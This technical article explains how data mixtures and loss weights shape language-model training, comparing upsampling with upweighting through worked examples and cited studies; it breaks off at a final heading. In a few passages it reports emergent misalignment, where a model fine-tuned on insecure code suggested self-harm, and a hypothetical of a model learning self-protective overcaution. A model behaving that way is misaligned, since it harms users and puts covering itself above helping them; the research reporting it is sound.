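# Data Mixture and Objective Weighting as Ways to Shape Model Behavior

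## What does it mean to change the data or to change the weights?

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on a large set of numbers inside the model, its parameters, and training adjusts these until the model predicts example text well. A developer who wants the finished model to do more or less of something can step in at two places. One is the text: which sources the model trains on, what share each source has, and how often each example comes round. The sources and their shares make up the data mixture. The other place is the objective, or loss, the number that training tries to lower. A developer can multiply some examples' contributions to that number so that they count for more, and such a multiplier is a weight. (Engineers also call the model's parameters its weights,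 which is a different use of the word.)

### How training works

At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, the loss there is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The loss of the whole text is the sum of the losses of all its tokens.

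To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew a little. It then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This update is one gradient step, and the learning rate controls its size. Each step uses a small random sample of the dataset, called a mini-batch, because going through the whole dataset every time would take far too much computation. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. Mini-batches are small only relative to the whole dataset. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a pretraining batch of 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens each, or about four million tokens, and a batch of 256 prompts for the later stages.

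Those stages matter because developers can change the data or the weights in each of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss but trains on example requests paired with good responses, so the model learns to answer.

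Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People say which of two responses they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so developers usually hold the language model close to where it started. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives the usual objective for this step, which training tries to raise:

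$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x. The second part is a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two models is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The reference model is usually the one produced by SFT. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning step, according to Lambert's summary. Later recipes use many more rounds and add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

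### One objective, several levers

Most of what a developer can adjust in these stages has a place in a single expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{s} p_s\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s} w_i \sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}(\theta)\;+\;\lambda R(\theta)$$

θ stands for the parameters, s runs over the sources, i over the n_s examples in a source, and t over the tokens in an example. ℓ is the next-token loss. If every w and m equals one, λ is zero, and each source has a share in proportion to its size, the expression shrinks to the plain average loss over all examples.

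The shares p_s are never negative and sum to one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as this list of shares, where p_s is the probability that the next training example comes from source s. Upsampling a source means raising its share above what its size alone would give.

In a run that draws N examples, N·p_s come from source s. That source contains n_s examples, so training passes over it N·p_s/n_s times on average. A developer who raises p_s or lengthens the run without increasing n_s may therefore repeat examples unintentionally. Writing new examples either raises n_s or adds another source to the sum.

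The example weight w_i sets how much each example counts in the objective, and upweighting means setting it above one. The model still trains on the same examples in the same proportions, which is how *DomainPilot* (2026) distinguishes reweighting from mixture optimization. The token weight m sets how much each token counts within an example. In SFT, developers usually set it to zero on the user's words, so that the model learns to write answers and not requests. This is called loss masking, and the model still reads the masked words as context. Other methods, such as Rho-1, select individual tokens by their loss.

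The last term, λR, is not tied to any particular example. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a KL penalty in SFT, adding to the ordinary loss a multiple of the KL divergence between the model in training and the original model, computed on the same training text. The paper also describes two levers, the training method and the training data. The KL penalty is part of the method, while interleaving, which mixes extra examples of good behavior into the fine-tuning set, is a change to the data.

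The expression also applies to reinforcement learning, with some adjustments. The model generates the examples itself, so the developer sets the shares of prompts rather than of finished texts. In the simplest algorithms, the reward serves as w_i, and a negative reward lowers a response's probability.

### 900 dialogues and 100 corrections

Suppose a developer has 1,000 SFT dialogues of about equal length. In 900 of them, the assistant handles ordinary requests. In the other 100, the user states something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant points out the mistake before answering. The developer wants a model that corrects people more readily, and can give those 100 dialogues more influence in training in at least four ways.

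| Change | Dialogues drawn in one pass | Corrections among them | Corrections' share of total loss weight | Distinct corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10% | 100 |
| Upsample the corrections threefold | 1,200 | 300 (25%) | 25% | 100 |
| Upweight the corrections threefold | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 25% | 100 |
| Write 100 new corrections | 1,100 | 200 (18%) | 18% | 200 |
| Drop 600 ordinary dialogues | 400 | 100 (25%) | 25% | 100 |

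Three of the changes give corrections the same 25% share, but the training runs differ. In a mini-batch of 20 dialogues, upsampling yields five corrections on average, each counted once, while upweighting leaves an average of two, each counted three times. At a 10% share of the data, about one such batch in eight contains no corrections, so upweighting has no effect on it.

Upweighting also raises the total weight from 1,000 to 1,200, which under plain gradient descent acts like a slightly higher learning rate. The developer can undo this by dividing every weight by 1.2, which gives each correction a weight of 2.5 and each ordinary dialogue a weight of 0.83. When the total is held fixed in this way, raising one group's weight always lowers the other's.

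Writing 100 new corrections raises the share to only 18%, and reaching 25% would take 200. Showing each of the old 100 twice would also give 18%, even though the content of the two runs differs. If the old corrections are all about geography, the new ones can cover dates, drug doses and code.

Dropping 600 ordinary dialogues shortens the pass to 400 draws, which saves compute if the developer stops there. If the developer trains for 1,200 draws anyway, the model sees each correction three times, exactly as with threefold upsampling. But it also sees each of the 300 remaining ordinary dialogues three times, so it gets only a third of the ordinary variety.

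The two remaining levers are token weights and a KL penalty. With token weights, the developer could triple the loss on only the sentence in which the assistant corrects the user and leave the rest of the reply at a weight of one. A KL penalty would discourage every departure from the starting model on these dialogues, including the one the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues worry that the penalty does not distinguish one kind of behavior change from another.

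### Where the two levers meet

The 600 dropped dialogues could just as well have stayed in the dataset with a weight of zero, and a correction that appears twice could have appeared once with a weight of two. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for adjusting data during training, formalizes this equivalence. Selecting data is reweighting in which every weight is zero or one. Mixing sources is reweighting in which all examples from a source have the same weight, equal to the source's share of the mixture divided by its number of examples. In the general case, each weight can be chosen freely, so in theory changing the data is a special case of changing the weights.

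The same framework still keeps three separate training modes, for both practical and mathematical reasons. Dropping an example before building the batch avoids spending computation on it, whereas a weighted example has to go through the model at least as far as its loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) also prove, in *Upsample or Upweight?*, that the equivalence holds when each step uses the full dataset but does not carry over to mini-batches. With token weights, masking a token differs from deleting it because a masked token still affects the predictions that come after it.

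### Three operations inside "mixture"

A list of shares does not show whether the developer shifted the balance between sources, repeated one of them, or added new content. For example, the multilingual web corpus mC4 holds 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, according to Li and colleagues. If a training run drew 100 billion tokens from these two languages and gave Swahili 5%, it would go through all the Swahili text five times but use less than 4% of the English. If the corpus held 10 billion Swahili tokens, the same 5% share could be filled without repeating any text. Some mixing rules account for repetition. UniMax, one of the methods in the survey by Chen and colleagues, spreads the shares evenly but caps how often any source may repeat.

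*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a source's exposure, meaning how much of its data the model sees, from its optimization scale, meaning how strongly errors on that source drive the updates. Raising a source's share of the data raises both, while raising its loss weight raises only the scale. The paper's experiments also show that the order of the data matters, which total shares don't capture. Models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. The model scored 36.62% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, when the mathematics came last, and 0.76% when it came first. The shares in the formula would need to change over time to describe such runs.

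The formula has a place for new content but doesn't specify what that content should be. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) defines data optimization as making better use of existing data, which excludes writing wholly new data. Developers have the widest choice when they write new data, which need not be dialogue. Anthropic distinguishes SFT on chat transcripts from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on machine-written texts in the style of pretraining data. Anthropic's documents have included fictional stories and direct discussions of who its model Claude is. The developer with the 100 corrections could similarly use stories or essays about an assistant that corrects users when they are wrong. It also matters which model generates the text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites evidence that SFT on another model's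 outputs can damage capabilities, which is one argument for on-policy data, text generated by the model being trained.

### What counts as success

Researchers commonly score a data mixture by the trained model's loss on held-out text. This measure is too coarse for shaping behavior, because a model could reach a very low loss on held-out corrections about geography and never correct anything else.

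So the behavior has to appear where the developer wants it, including in situations the training set lacks, such as a wrong date or a bug that the user insists is not there. It also has to be absent where nobody wants it. A model that disputes true statements, or interrupts a novelist whose invented Australia has Sydney as its capital, has learned the wrong lesson from the 100 dialogues. A far stranger case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad bad behavior. Kaczér and colleagues describe a model that trained on deliberately insecure code and then suggested self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of the values it intends for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith raise a milder version of this problem as a risk, not an experimental result. A model trained to recommend professional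 help in every emotional conversation, even when that does not serve the person, might generalize that it cares more about covering itself than about helping the person.

The model must also keep its other abilities. Kaczér and colleagues test for this when evaluating defenses against emergent misalignment. A defense must prevent the broad bad behavior while still letting the model learn harmless tasks, give coherent answers, and learn the narrow lesson itself, even when that lesson is bad. The last requirement matters because a method that taught the model nothing would score well on a test that measured only how far the bad behavior spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when training updates all of a model's layers, learning inside the training domain and spread outside it rise together along a consistent line. In the settings tested, tuning and regularization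 generally could not limit the spread without also limiting the wanted learning.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behavior while leaving capabilities intact. If the developer trains the model again after the corrections, earlier test results may not apply to the model that users get.

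## Is doubling an example's weight the same as showing it twice?

Doubling an example's weight is the same as showing it twice if each training step uses the whole dataset. With random mini-batches, the two match only on average. The differences from batch to batch affect how quickly a model learns from a small source and how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

Suppose the developer with 900 ordinary dialogues and 100 corrections now wants the corrections to provide half of the training signal. The developer can upsample them to half of all draws, or leave them at 10% of draws and increase their weight in the loss.

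### The proof for the full dataset

Let a dataset have N examples, n_s of them from source s. The source's natural share is q_s = n_s/N, and the developer wants a share of p_s instead. Li and colleagues, in *Upsample or Upweight?*, set each example's weight to the target share divided by the natural share, so w_s = p_s/q_s. The weighted average loss is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s\sum_{i\in s} w_s\,\ell_i \;=\; \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\cdot\frac{p_s}{q_s}\cdot\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s}\ell_i \;=\; \sum_s p_s\,\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i\in s}\ell_i$$

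The right-hand side is the expected loss of an example drawn from source s with probability p_s, which is the upsampling objective. The two objectives are therefore the same function of the model's parameters. Their gradients are equal everywhere, so gradient descent on the full dataset takes the same steps from the same starting point. Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for one family of target shares, but the algebra works for any shares, as long as every source with a nonzero share has at least one example.

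An ordinary dialogue gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a correction gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weights average one over the dataset, so the total weight stays the same.

### What a random mini-batch changes

With mini-batches of 32 dialogues, both methods also give the right gradient on average, but the gradient usually varies more from batch to batch with weighting than with duplication.

| In batches of 32 | Upweighting | Upsampling |
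|---|---|---|
| Average number of corrections | 3.2 | 16 |
| Weight of each correction | 5 | 1 |
| Average total weight of the corrections | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of that total | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Batches with no correction at all | 3.4% | fewer than one in a billion |
| Mean squared weight | 2.78 | 1 |

With weights, the corrections' share of a batch's total weight depends on how many the batch happens to contain. One correction makes up less than a quarter of the total, and six make up more than two thirds.

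The last row of the table is the quantity that enters the variance. For a single random draw, the expected squared length of the gradient is Σ q_s w_s² G_s under upweighting and Σ p_s G_s under upsampling, where G_s is the average squared gradient length in source s. If G is the same in both sources, the first sum is G times the mean squared weight, which is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78. The second sum is just G, because every weight is one under upsampling. Subtracting the squared length of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods, gives the two variances. Under this assumption, upweighting never has the smaller variance, because numbers that average one have a mean square of at least one. If the average gradient is also small compared with the gradients of single examples, the developer would need batches of about 89 dialogues under upweighting to match the noise of batches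 of 32 under upsampling.

Which method is less noisy depends on the assumption about G, which Li and colleagues make in their proof when they take the squared gradient out of the sum over sources. If the ordinary dialogues had squared gradients more than nine times as large as those of the corrections, upweighting would be less noisy. That could happen if the corrections were short and formulaic and the model already predicted most of their words.

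*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule. In this approach, the loss weights define the objective, and the sampling rates are chosen to reduce noise in the estimate of its gradient. The best number of examples to draw from a source is proportional to its share of the objective times the spread of its gradients. If both groups of dialogues have the same spread, a batch of 32 should contain 16 of each, which is plain upsampling. If the ordinary dialogues have three times the spread, the batch should contain 24 of them and eight corrections, with loss weights of 0.67 and 2 respectively.

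The two controls can even favor different sources. In one of their linear regression tests, the method gave a larger loss weight to the source with cleaner labels but drew more examples from the noisier one. Their tests involve only small models. On a set of handwritten digits with some wrong labels in one half, changing the sampling rates made no visible difference, probably because the two halves had nearly the same gradient spread.

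Larger batches reduce the noise under either method. At the OLMo 2 pretraining batch size of 1,024 rows, a source that fills 10% of the rows appears in practically every batch, but one that fills 0.1% is still absent from 36% of batches. Developers also have an engineering reason to accept some noise, because according to *DomainPilot*, a weight changes only the loss computation, while changing the sampling rates from batch to batch disrupts sequential data reading and can leave processors idle.

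### Translation with a small language

Li and colleagues tested the variance argument on machine translation. They trained a transformer to translate English into both Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, and a language with much more data, such as Czech, with 56 million. They set the target shares with a sampling temperature τ, which makes each language's share proportional to its number of sentence pairs, n_s, raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1 the shares are the natural ones, and as τ rises they approach equality. At each temperature, they compared upsampling with sampling at the natural shares and weighting the examples to match the target shares.

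Romanian makes up only 1.1% of the Czech–Romanian data. Applying the formulas above to these sizes shows how extreme the weights become:

| Temperature | Romanian share | Weight on Romanian | Mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 18% | 17 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 29% | 27 | 8.3 |

Li and colleagues prove that this gap in variance grows with the temperature. In their Czech–Romanian runs, the variance of the gradient's length across mini-batches was 2.25 with weights and 0.62 with upsampling. The theorem is about the full gradient, for which length is only a proxy, but the difference is in the predicted direction. Validation loss on Romanian fell faster with upsampling at every temperature they tried, and the advantage was largest at the highest temperature.

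Faster learning also led to overfitting. When the model trained on Romanian and French at temperatures of 3 and 5, it began to overfit the Romanian data, improving on the training sentences while getting worse on new ones. French was still improving at that point, so no stopping point was good for both languages. Repeating a small dataset can thus cause overfitting while the large one still needs training. Given enough steps, upsampling and upweighting reached the same validation loss, as the full-dataset proof would suggest.

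Their remedy, called Cooldown, starts at a temperature of τ = 5 and switches to τ = 1 halfway through training. They tested it on translation from English into several languages, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. Compared with natural sampling throughout, Cooldown lowered the average for the large languages from 28.3 to 28.1. It raised the average for the small languages from 30.4 to 32.4 in the results table, a gain of 2.0 points, although the paper's text gives 3.1. Hausa gained 5.5 points, but Uyghur gained only 0.2. A constant temperature of 5 gave the small languages the same average as Cooldown but left the large ones 1.5 points lower.

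Cooldown also did well in language modeling on English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili. Swahili loss fell from 4.09 with natural sampling to 2.94 with Cooldown, while English loss rose from 2.67 to 2.75. In a separate translation test with Chinese and Romanian, upsampling Romanian early, as Cooldown does, worked better than upsampling it late.

Constant upsampling has also hurt the large languages in newer models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared natural and temperature sampling at a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens. With 25 languages in the mixture, temperature sampling lowered scores on all nine English tests, including from 75.1% to 63.6% on a story-completion test. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter multilingual model, also found that stronger upsampling helped small languages and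 hurt large ones. These comparisons are about which target shares to choose, and a developer who uses weights has to make that choice too.

### Why a large weight needs a smaller step

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, show that the noise can also lead training to the wrong minimum. By resampling, they mean changing how often each group is drawn. In their example, the loss depends on a single parameter θ and has two valleys, at θ = −1 and θ = 1. Examples from group 1 have a slope only in the left valley, and examples from group 2 only in the right one. The target shares are 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the right valley deeper, so training should end there. But group 1 makes up 90% of the data and group 2 makes up 10%, so reweighting gives group 2 a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6.

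Suppose that θ is close to 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and each step uses one example. Examples from group 1 leave θ where it is. Under resampling, a group 2 example comes up 60% of the time and halves the distance to the bottom of the valley. Under reweighting, it comes up 10% of the time, with a step six times as long, which leaves θ on the other side of the bottom and twice as far away.

On average, both methods shrink the signed distance to 70% of its value at each step. But resampling multiplies the average squared distance by 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 = 0.55 per step, while reweighting multiplies it by 0.1 × (−2)² + 0.9 = 1.30. The weighted run therefore moves further out until it falls into the shallower valley, where the weight is only 0.44 and the run settles down.

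For the deeper valley, the paper's stability conditions simplify to a maximum learning rate of 2 for resampling and 2 divided by the weight for reweighting, which is one third in this example. A developer can restore stability by lowering the learning rate, but then the model learns more slowly from everything else too.

Even a low learning rate may not be enough. In a second example, with V-shaped valleys and a learning rate of 0.12, the weighted run started near the deeper valley but ended up in the shallower one, while the resampled run stayed in the deeper one. With weights, the gradient's variance is about 180 times as large in the deeper valley as in the shallower one, so random steps push a run out of the deeper valley more easily. With resampling, the variance is nearly the same in both.

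These examples have one parameter and use one data point per step, and larger batches would average out much of the noise. An and colleagues also trained small neural networks with batches of 32 or 100. One network predicted which bank clients would open a term deposit, using data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, resampling scored 0.952, reweighting 0.931, and no correction 0.928. The bank test used the optimizer's default settings, so it does not show how well reweighting would have done with a learning rate tuned for it.

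### Adam and the size of a weight

That optimizer was Adam. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, such as AdamW, instead of plain gradient descent. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the first average as setting the direction of the step and the second as setting its units.

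If a developer multiplies every loss by ten, both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL* (2026), a study of diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise, points out that relative weights do not cancel this way. Tripling the weight on the corrections therefore still shifts the balance toward them, though the rise in total weight matters little under Adam.

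How far the balance shifts depends on which parameters the examples share. Suppose only corrections affect a parameter, and each correction has the same gradient g there. With one dialogue per batch, Adam's average gradient settles near 0.1·w·g and its average square near 0.1·w²·g². The ratio of the first to the square root of the second is √0.1 = 0.32, whatever the weight w. Drawing corrections half of the time raises this ratio to √0.5 = 0.71. The weight therefore has no effect on this parameter's typical step, while upsampling more than doubles it. In batches of 32, the ratios are 0.88 and 0.98, so the advantage of upsampling mostly disappears. The weight does matter if ordinary dialogues push the same parameter in another direction, because it changes which group dominates the average.

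Rare words may be close to the first of these situations. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) weighted rare classes more heavily in several small models, including a transformer that predicts words. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency consistently helped stochastic gradient descent, but adding weights to Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone. However, the paper measured ordinary unweighted loss, and a developer who upweights corrections wants a different balance from the one that minimizing that loss would produce.

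Rare examples with large weights can also cause trouble because Adam's running averages give less and less weight to old gradients. At the setting used in the Romanian experiments, the contribution of one large squared gradient halves about every 34 steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes simple problems in which the contribution of a large past gradient decays so quickly that Adam's later steps become too big. A heavily weighted source that appears once in several hundred steps could plausibly create similar conditions.

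### Clipping can undo a weight

Many training programs also clip gradients, shortening any gradient that exceeds a set length to that length. This limits the damage from an unusual batch, but *U-Clip* (2023) explains that it also biases the updates. A weighted mini-batch then no longer gives the right gradient on average.

Suppose every dialogue has a gradient of length one before weighting, each batch contains one dialogue, and clipping limits the gradient's length to one. Clipping leaves an ordinary dialogue weighted 0.56 unchanged, but it cuts the gradient of a correction weighted 5 from length five to one. The corrections' share of the total gradient length falls from the intended 50% to 17%. With upsampling, no gradient exceeds the limit, so the share stays at 50%. The effect is weaker in larger batches, but clipping is still most likely to shrink the gradients of batches with many corrections.

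The same mechanism appears without deliberate weights in differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. It clips each example's gradient separately. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that a tight clipping bound shifts influence from hard examples and classes to easy ones. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) gives an extreme toy case in which an automatic rule keeps shrinking the bound until the update amounts to a majority vote. Clipping tends to hold back the examples a developer usually upweights, because they show something the model does not yet do well.

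Limiting an example's influence is sometimes useful. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studied a fine-tuning method that estimates gradients from loss values alone, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The examples clipped most often had wrong labels or were ambiguous. Reducing the influence of the mislabeled examples improved accuracy, but doing the same for the ambiguous ones made the model overconfident.

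A developer can also cap the weights directly. *Leveraging Importance Weights in Subset Selection* (2023) does this because very large weights can make training unstable. The cap changes the objective in a known way. For example, lowering the weight of the corrections from 5 to 3 reduces their share of the total weight from 50% to 37.5%.

### Weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

A recent language-model experiment seems to weaken the case against weights. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues (not the group behind *Upsample or Upweight?*) varied only the loss weight on mathematics. Every weighted run used the same amounts of knowledge text and mathematics as the paper's experiment on data order, but mixed the two throughout training. The table gives the AdamW results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K. The last row is a run with equal amounts of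 both kinds of text and no extra weight.

| Mathematics tokens | Weight on mathematics | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 billion | 1 | 31.30% | 21.91% |
| 3.75 billion | 2 | 32.03% | 31.24% |
| 3.75 billion | 4 | 31.83% | 39.20% |
| 3.75 billion | 7 | 31.14% | 41.39% |
| 15 billion | 1 | 31.58% | 54.66% |

Doubling the weight improved both scores, and also did so with two other optimizers. So a relative weight can have a large effect under an optimizer that rescales gradients, at least when the sources share most of the model's parameters.

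The paper's explanation is that weighting gives each source its own effective learning rate. This is exact for stochastic gradient descent but approximate for the optimizers in the experiment. In a simplified model where two sources affect separate parameters, the paper proves that no other mixture with one shared learning rate can match reweighting on both sources. Raising one source's share lowers the other's, which makes the other's gradient noisier. Another mixture may still do better than reweighting on one of the two sources.

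The last two rows come close to comparing upweighting with upsampling. After loss masking, mathematics carries about 44% of the total loss weight in both, yet the run with more mathematics scored 13 points higher on GSM8K and slightly higher on MMLU. This difference cannot be attributed to gradient noise alone, because that run trained on four times as much mathematics, probably most of it new text, and the sevenfold weight took effect only after the first 35% of training. Each figure comes from a single run.

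The same paper proposes a rule that automatically weights each source in proportion to one over the square root of its current loss. In a longer run of 240 billion tokens that included code, the rule raised GSM8K from 29.72% to 46.78% and MMLU from 34.13% to 34.96%. It worked less well when mathematics already made up half of the text, where it still raised GSM8K but lowered MMLU by 0.5 to 0.9 points with each of the three optimizers. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of weights on its classifiers faded after many passes over the data, and none of these language-model runs made that many passes.

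## Why can extra weight leave no trace in the trained model?

Extra weight can leave no trace when the model can fit every training example. Weights determine how training trades error on one example against error on another. If the model can bring the loss on every example toward zero, there is no tradeoff to make, and a long enough run produces nearly the same model whatever the weights were. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, and it applies only partly to language models because their training text often continues similar passages in different ways.

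### Cats, dogs and a weight of 256

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 weight ratios, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or full passes over the dataset. Then they counted how often each network answered "dog" on new photographs of cats and dogs, on images of eight other kinds of object, and on random noise.

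Early in training, giving a class more weight made the model predict it more often. This effect then shrank, and by the end the weight ratio had no clear relation to the share of images labeled as dogs. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label. When only the random starting point changed, 78% of the runs agreed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs, but changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random starting point.

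The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained with Adam, and when they gave 5% of the training images the wrong label. The wrong labels made the two classes overlap, but the network could still fit every image by memorizing the mislabeled ones. Removing images from one class did shift the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, did not. Relying on the penalty is awkward for a developer because a weight's influence then depends on the penalty's strength, which has nothing to do with the intended balance. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog test on a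 smaller scale and saw the differently weighted networks converge at around epoch 230. Dropout again did not help, and the L2 penalty helped only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs.

### A weight of 10 is worth 2.3 units of margin

The explanation starts from the margin z, which is the classifier's score for an example, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is very close to e^(−z) once the margin is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

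$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}$$

An example with a weight of 10 therefore has the same loss as an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by log 10, or about 2.3. That difference is large when typical margins are around 3 but trivial when they are around 300. Margins keep growing after a model classifies every example correctly. In a linear model, doubling all the parameters then doubles every margin and lowers every loss without moving the boundary. The boundary depends only on the ratios between margins, and a constant difference of 2.3 affects those ratios less as the margins grow.

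A case with two examples has an exact solution. The negative example is at x = −1 with a weight of 1, and the positive one is at x = 1 with a weight of 10. The score is ax + b, both parameters start at zero, the loss on an example with margin z is e^(−z), and the steps are very small. After training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the positive example has a margin of log(20t + 1) and the negative one has a margin of log(2t + 1).

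| Training time | Margin of the weighted example | Margin of the other example | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.3 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 9.9 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 14.5 | −0.07 |

Without the weight, the boundary would stay at zero. The weight first pushes it almost halfway to the negative example. The boundary then moves slowly back toward zero, because the difference between the margins settles at 2.3 while both margins keep rising. Training a hundred times longer, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, moves the boundary only from −0.10 to −0.07.

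Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear models on data that a straight boundary can separate. Whatever the weights, gradient descent converges to the max-margin boundary, the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Up to a constant factor, the remaining distance after t steps is at most

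$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}$$

Here n is the number of examples, γ* is the largest achievable margin, and every weight lies between 1/M and M before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The vector p* lists how much each example determines the max-margin boundary. Weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training approaches the boundary but not where it ends up. Training approaches it faster if the large weights are on the examples closest to the boundary. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues prove the weaker statement that, with a vanishingly small penalty on the parameters, the margin relative to the size of the parameters reaches the same maximum under any weights.

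This also explains why L2 and dropout give different results. An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so log w remains a noticeable part of the margin. Early stopping has the same effect, but dropout doesn't limit parameter growth.

The effect of duplicating examples fades in the same way. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that repeating examples does not move the max-margin boundary, since a copy lies where the original does. A new example can move the boundary, however small its weight. In the two-example case, adding a positive example at x = 0.4 moves the final boundary from 0 to −0.3, and deleting that example moves it back.

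### Losses that keep the weight alive

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the exponential shape of the loss. For large margins, they use a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. A weight w then divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, because w/z = 1/(z/w), so its effect does not fade as margins grow. With this loss and a weight of 10, the boundary in the two-example case settles at about −0.37.

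The weighted margin in that case ends up 2.15 times as large as the other, which is the cube root of the weight. Wang and colleagues find the same cube root in their analysis of two classes of unequal size, so by their theorem the weight should be roughly the cube of the imbalance. For a class with a tenth as many examples, that is about 1,000. They also trained neural networks on ten times as many cats as dogs and on photographs of faces, continuing after the networks reached perfect training accuracy. Weights did little under the ordinary loss but raised test accuracy under the new one, which beat the weighted ordinary loss by as much as 9%. Stopping training early also made weights useful under the ordinary loss.

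The exponential tail can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of weights also disappears under squared loss, which has no such tail. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model, every update adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly, so weights change the path training takes but not the final parameters. The proof also covers methods that keep adjusting the weights during training, provided the weights settle at values above zero, since a weight of zero would remove the example. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks and show that regularization helps only if it is strong enough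 to make the model fit its training data clearly worse.

### Small groups and large models

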